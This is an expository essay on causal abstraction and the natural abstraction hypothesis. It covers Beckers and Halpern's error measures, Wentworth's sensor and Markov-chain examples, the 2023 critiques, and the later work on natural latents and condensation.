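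Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, had already defined a way to measure a high-level model's error. For each allowed intervention and context, they take the distance between the high-level states that the two routes reach. If the largest such distance is at most α, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error α. An error of zero gives τ-abstraction. Their running example is a model of El Niño that condenses maps of wind speed and sea temperature over the equatorial Pacific into two variables. Its predictions are close but not exact. The user must choose how to measure distance, because researchers may care about errors in different variables.

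The worst case is often too severe a test. Someone who sets a room to 70°F does not expect the heater to reach that average by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Beckers and colleagues therefore add an *intervention distribution*, the probability that each low-level intervention implements a given high-level intervention. A heater with a fan, for example, will probably spread the heat fairly evenly. They average the error over this distribution and over contexts, then take the largest average across high-level interventions.

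The worst-case error can be much larger than the expected error. Suppose the invented sensor's display shows the average, except that it shows 0 when the two readings differ by more than 3. The high-level model predicts a display of 1 after do(M = 1). That is right for readings of (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 0), but wrong by 1 for (3, −1) and (−1, 3), so the worst-case error is 1. If we draw the readings in proportion to how often they occur naturally when the average is 1, the last two pairs have a combined probability of 0.02/0.82, and the expected error is about 0.024.

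Under both Wentworth's remedy and the intervention distribution, the high-level model's accuracy depends on who intervenes and how. A saboteur who knew about the display could choose (3, −1) every time, which would make the figure of 0.024 irrelevant.

### What observed probabilities cannot reveal

The Markov blanket test from the sensor model checks whether a summary of M preserves the joint distribution of the variables around M. A summary can pass this test even if an intervention would make the information it drops matter. As another invented example, let Y = M AND Z, where M is 0 or 1 with equal probability and Z is always 0. Y is then always 0, so P(Y, Z | M) is the same for both values of M, and a constant passes the test as a summary of M. But under do(Z = 1), Y equals M, and the model that dropped M cannot predict Y.

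The exact test would detect that M matters if Z were 1 even occasionally. With P(Z = 1) = 0.01, M and the pair (Y, Z) share 0.01 bits of information, because Y reveals M completely 1% of the time. A modeller willing to lose 0.01 bits would still discard M, and would then be wrong about Y half the time after do(Z = 1). Beckers and Halpern found this weakness in exact transformations, where convenient probabilities can hide a difference between models. Anyone who wants the simple model to support do(Z = 1) has to test the summary under that intervention as well.

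Wentworth shows the same weakness with a node that detects interventions. Several instruments measure a hidden variable, and the node switches from 0 to 1 if one of the readings is an outlier. Without noise or interventions, the readings always agree, so the node stays at 0 and a modeller might leave it out. Forcing one reading to a different value switches the node to 1, but forcing all the readings to the same wrong value does not. In a sensor with such a node, readings of (1, 1) and (3, −1) no longer have the same effects, and M would need to include the spread of the readings as well as their average.

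### High-level arrows without low-level counterparts

Wentworth also describes systems where the high-level arrows do not follow the low-level ones, even after variables are merged or omitted. In the simplest, background conditions B determine X almost completely, and a map of X, such as a computer's estimate, is calculated from B without measuring X. If the estimate is good, the system behaves as if there were an arrow from X to the map. A model with that arrow correctly predicts observations and the effects of setting B or the map. It wrongly predicts that setting X would change the map, which would actually keep the value that B implies.

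Wentworth's repair lets do(X = x) in the high-level model stand for setting both X and the map to x in the low-level model. He admits this looks rather silly here, but it makes more sense when the map guides a controller that acts on another variable and makes it respond as if X caused it. The repair satisfies the equation for exact transformations, but the same manoeuvre led Beckers and Halpern to derive ω from τ, so the result is not a τ-abstraction. The repair also breaks the rule about order if setting the map alone is allowed, because that intervention is part of the low-level intervention but not of do(X = x).

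A thermostat is an everyday example. Its one-arrow model correctly predicts that turning the knob changes the temperature in the long run, and that holding the room at some other temperature by external means will not move the knob. It can't predict the effect of unplugging the heater, because the model doesn't include the heater. In *Cartographic Processes*, Wentworth compares the thermostat with a thermometer. A thermometer makes its readout match the room, while a thermostat makes the room match its readout, so the room acts as the thermostat's map.

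From these cases, Wentworth conjectured in August 2019 that merging variables and map-making processes together account for every match between a causal map and a causal territory, with controllers counting as map-making in reverse. He expected the idea to be easy to formalise but left it informal, and nobody seems to have proved or refuted it since. The device with two coins and a switch shows why it is hard to refute. Merging its variables does not produce Z1 and Z2, so the device is a counterexample unless it counts as a map-making process, which it might on a generous reading because its displays report the coins. The conjecture can't be tested properly until someone defines "map-making process".

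Overlapping variables like Z1 and Z2 are a practical concern in neural networks, where one concept may be spread over many neurons that also help represent other concepts. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to such cases by translating the neurons' activity into new variables before merging any variables. They also use the theory to describe, in shared terms, different methods that look for understandable algorithms inside trained networks.

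## From neighbouring variables to the natural abstraction hypothesis

The sensor's summary had to keep whatever was relevant to any variable outside the list of measurements. Few physical systems shrink much under so strict a rule. The exact voltage in a wire affects the voltage in the wire beside it, so an engineer who had to preserve that relationship could never replace voltages with ones and zeros. In early 2020 Wentworth relaxed the rule. One picks a variable Xi and a set S of variables around it, including Xi itself, and requires only that

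P(variables outside S | f(Xi)) = P(variables outside S | Xi).

In a well-designed circuit, S contains the nearby voltages, and only whether the wire is high or low matters further away. In a fluid, Xi can be the position and momentum of every particle in a small cell. Wentworth expects that, with even a little outside noise, only the number of particles and their total momentum matter to distant cells. But these abstractions may give wrong answers to questions about variables inside S. The sensor is the special case where S contains only the measurements.

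The direct effects of Xi must all respond to the same value, as in the earlier example of the two displays. Wentworth therefore chooses one representative value of Xi for each value of the summary, such as the supply voltage for "high" and the ground voltage for "low", and gives it to all the direct effects. The choice of representative does not affect the answers to distant queries.

### A Markov chain with two merged states

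Wentworth's worked example is a six-state Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. The causal model is X0 → X1 → X2 → …, with one variable for each time step. S runs from X0 to X(t+m−1), so a summary of Xt only has to support predictions at least m steps ahead. For large m, Wentworth merges states 5 and 6 into one group and states 2, 3 and 4 into another, because the states in each group lead to almost the same long-run probabilities.

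He gives no probabilities, so these are invented. From state 5, the chain stays at 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise moves to 6. From state 6, it always returns to 5.

Suppose the chain is in state 6 at time t−1. It must then be in 5 at time t, and it returns to 6 at time t+1 with probability 0.9. Now merge states 5 and 6 at time t into a group B, with 6 as the representative. The high-level model records only that Xt is in B and calculates the next state as if Xt were 6, so it gives state 6 a probability of 0 at time t+1. Making 5 the representative would correct this result, but the model would then be wrong when the chain is in 5 at time t−1. The true probability of state 6 at time t+1 is then 0.09, and the model would give 0.9.

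Further ahead, the choice between 5 and 6 matters less and less:

| Steps ahead | P(state 5), starting from 5 | P(state 5), starting from 6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.529 | 0.524 | 0.005 |

The difference after m steps is exactly 0.9^m, which never reaches zero. Under the condition as written, the two states therefore can't be merged at any finite distance, so Wentworth's example needs an approximate version. He writes "approximately" at the relevant points but doesn't specify how close the approximation must be. A tolerance of about 0.005 requires a distance of about 50 steps.

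Merging works only because the chain sometimes stays in state 5. If 5 always led to 6, the chain would alternate perfectly, and anyone who knew the starting state could predict every later one. Wentworth's informal test for a group is therefore that each state can be reached from every other and that some transition disrupts such oscillations.

Merging the states at every time step gives a smaller chain that moves between groups and still supports distant queries about the original states. A chain that has been in B for a long time is in state 6 with probability 0.474, which is close to the true probability, 0.476, of being in state 6 fifty steps after starting there.

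### From one variable to a whole system

Wentworth generalised the idea in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020). Someone planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles can choose streets in Los Angeles while ignoring everything about the route out of San Francisco except the choice of highway and the rough arrival time.

In the post, Wentworth applies the neighbourhood condition by averaging over nearby variables that change how much Xi matters. This can change whether the summary has to keep M in the XOR example, where Y is 1 if exactly one of M and a coin toss Z is 1. If Z and Y are both far away, the summary has to keep M. If Z counts as nearby, averaging over it makes Y equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever M is, so the summary can drop M.

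Wentworth adds that, for planning, the summary must still work when someone intervenes on it or on distant variables. A commenter asked how this deals with leaks such as row hammer, an attack in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells flips bits in a neighbouring row. During such an attack, the exact charges in the cells matter to the rest of the computer.

By June 2020 Wentworth preferred to summarise many parts of a system at once. Let L1 to Lk be low-level parts, no two of them near each other, and let H1 to Hk be their summaries. Then

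P(L1, …, Lk, H1, …, Hk) = P(H1, …, Hk) × P(L1 | H1) × … × P(Lk | Hk).

Distant parts are independent given their summaries. Wentworth derived this from the neighbourhood condition by replacing low-level variables with their summaries one at a time. In the invented chain, the states at times 0, 50 and 100 are nearly independent given the group at each time. He also gave versions for interventions, including the sampled ones described earlier.

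This partly answers his worry about "cheating", since he no longer picks the queries to fit the map. But someone still has to decide which variables count as near, and the XOR example shows how much that choice can matter.

### The hypothesis and the argument about goals

None of this says that the summaries will be small, or that anyone will use them. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, made those further claims and separated them:

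- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system can carry the information that is relevant far away.
- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

He regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims and convergence as a more mathematical one.

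Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the appeal with the problem of predicting the velocity of particle 57 in a box of gas after a long time. Without almost perfect knowledge of the starting conditions and enormous computing power, the best available prediction is a probability distribution determined by the average energy. Even a superintelligence would have to use the same distribution. Soares calls it a "wild hope" that concepts like "tree" and "window" resemble energy in this respect.

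The oldest objection is that useful summaries depend on goals. In the exchange about DNA and MD5 hashes under Wentworth's December 2019 post, Donald Hobson compared abstraction to music compression, which is designed around the defects of human ears. Wentworth replied that every territory has a shortest lossless description, whatever anyone's goals, and that people who discard information can often reuse that description's methods. This gives more reason to expect people to share methods of description than to expect them to discard the same things, which was what Hobson doubted.

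Wentworth can give a better reply in terms of information at a distance. Hobson had noted that the hash of a DNA string becomes a useful concept if someone connects a hash detector to something important. In the comments on the 2021 post, a reader said more generally that influential agents can make an unnatural abstraction natural by using it, and Wentworth agreed. Goals then count as facts about the territory, because they change what has distant effects.

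Goals also affect which distant variables a person cares about, as with the sensor's user and the engineer. This is harmless in the toy models, where the modeller states which variables matter, but it is a problem for convergence, which requires different minds to care about much the same variables. Another reader of the 2021 post gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a third island and track its position against the stars as they sail. Some Western anthropologists thought the island was an emergency refuge, although it might not exist.

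Wentworth accepted that values play some role in which abstractions people use, but claimed that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. Someone who has never seen snow may lack the concept, but two people who have it won't have slightly different versions. He thinks this explains how people can learn a word from a few examples. The claim doesn't really deal with the navigators, whose concepts differed so much from the anthropologists' that they were hard to translate at all.

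### The critiques of 2023

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, broke the research programme into nine claims and checked which ones the mathematics supported. They found no theorem showing that different minds converge on the same abstractions, that the abstractions are discrete, or that the summaries are low-dimensional. Wentworth had written that the low-dimensionality claim was "now basically proven", while noting that he had not yet addressed dimension. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that dimension was the whole point of the claim.

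Chan and colleagues did prove one of Wentworth's main results, the telephone theorem, in full. Under this theorem, information passed along an endless chain of variables is, in the limit, either perfectly conserved or completely lost. In the invented chain, the group is conserved and the difference between 5 and 6 is lost. But the theorem applies only in the limit, and ten steps along this chain the difference is still 0.35. Chan and colleagues point out that most useful abstractions apply at intermediate distances. The speed of a rotating gear, for example, matters a few feet away but is irrelevant in another galaxy.

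They also object that the definitions depend on the choice of variables. By 2023 Wentworth was describing natural abstractions as redundant information, which is information recoverable from many different parts of a system. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, either particle's position is enough to work out which side both are on. This shared information can disappear if one instead describes the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them.

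The sensor example shows that this objection applies to redundancy but not to Wentworth's 2019 summary. Two measurements with Gaussian noise of equal variance both carry information about the patient, so that information is redundant. If we record their sum and difference instead, the sum carries all the information about the patient and the difference carries none, so nothing is redundant. Wentworth bundles the measurements into one node before summarising them. That node contains the same information in either form, so the average is still a sufficient summary.

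Wentworth conceded several errors to the three critics:

- A proof that was meant to connect natural abstractions to exponential families was wrong. He put the chance that the statement itself was false at 80%.
- The first theorem in his post on redundant information had an incorrect proof sketch and might be false.
- He was less confident in his particular definitions of redundant information than in most of his other claims.

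None of these concessions affects the sensor example, because its compact summaries rely on an exponential family that is assumed from the start. The failed proof was meant to derive such a family.

The critics also complained that there had been no major experiments, although Wentworth considers the hypothesis mainly empirical. The evidence they collected from neural networks was mixed. Image-recognition networks often learn similar features, but different training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently. In a later review, one of the three critics stood by the criticisms. The reviewer recalled finding surprisingly little disagreement in a brief exchange with Wentworth, but still considered his writing on the subject far too optimistic.

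Soares published a harsher review the same month. He focused on a theorem about repeatedly resampling variables, which Wentworth confirmed works only with infinitely many variables. Soares also built an example in which the result in the limit differed from the limit of the finite results. He asked what such a theorem could teach anyone about windows, since there are only finitely many of them. He did not doubt that the theorem was true, and he thought someone could probably repair it. His objection does not apply to the sensor, which needs only two measurements, or to the Markov chain, where one can calculate the error at every distance.

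### Natural latents and the sensor

Wentworth's later work with David Lorell deals directly with finite systems and approximation. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define a natural latent over observed variables X1 to Xn as a variable Λ that satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X1 to Xn are independent given Λ.
- **Redundancy:** each Xi on its own is enough to determine Λ.

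In the approximate version, each condition may fail by a small number of bits. The central theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. For example, with two observations, whatever they share must pass through the mediator. A redundant variable consists entirely of shared information, so the mediator must contain it.

This gives a condition for translating between two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X1 and X2. Each explains the connection between the two observations with a hidden variable that satisfies mediation. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he chose. Conversely, only a natural latent has this guarantee, because Bob could use X1 or X2 itself as his hidden variable, so each observation must determine Alice's.

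An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), uses a weaker redundancy condition, which requires only that one can recover Λ with any single observation left out. This suits an ordinary sensor better. The patient's X satisfies mediation exactly, because the measurements are independent given X. Suppose X is 0 or 1 with equal probability and each measurement is right 80% of the time. A single measurement then leaves 0.72 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about X, so strong redundancy fails badly. But with 21 measurements, one can leave any of them out and take the majority of the other 20, which is tied or wrong only about 0.3% of the time. Splitting many measurements into two halves and treating each half as one observation gives strong redundancy as well. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this for rolls of a biased die.

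The average itself is not a natural latent. The average and all the measurements but one determine the missing measurement, so the measurements are not independent given the average. *Natural Latents: The Math* makes the same point about the observed frequencies of die rolls. The high-level node of the 2019 model is therefore different from the natural latent of the later theory, as the invented two-measurement sensor shows. Its repaired summary records the average, which is included only for the display, and whether the readings are odd or even. The odd-or-even part equals X, and a single reading reveals it, so it is an exact natural latent even with two readings.

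The Markov chain also fits the later theory. Wentworth and Lorell expect a natural latent between a chain's current state and its state much later whenever part of the state is almost certainly conserved and the rest is lost. In the example, the conserved part is the group.

### Results of 2026

The patient's X is hidden, and even a long list of measurements doesn't quite determine it. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that some summary calculated from the measurements does almost as well as X, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step. A year later, Lorell (2026) proved the result in *Redux* with the help of language models and the proof checker Lean. For any two observed variables with finitely many values, there is a summary calculated from them whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of any hidden variable.

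The size of the constant matters in practice. If X has two values and a total error of 0.001 bits, the theorem guarantees a summary with an error of at most 1.77 bits, which is worse than the maximum error of 1 bit from keeping no summary at all. Contributors in the comments have since reduced the constant to 96, which brings the guarantee in this example below 0.1 bits, and have shown that the constant can't go below about 1.95. One of them also extended the result to any number of variables, under both the strong and the weak redundancy conditions, but doubted that the problem was especially important to the wider programme.

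*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) addresses the complaint by Chan and colleagues that the theory defined only one undivided abstraction for a whole system. Condensation, a theory by Sam Eisenstat, allows many hidden variables and attaches each one to exactly the observations it helps explain. For points in four clusters that form two larger groups, it might use a variable for the centre of each cluster, one for the centre of each group, and one for the shape all the clusters share. If two agents find perfect condensations of the same observations, each of these variables in one agent's model is a function of the corresponding variable and those above it in the other's. Natural latents are the special case with a single shared variable. The agents must still start by dividing the world into the same observations, so the objection about the choice of variables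 also applies to condensation.
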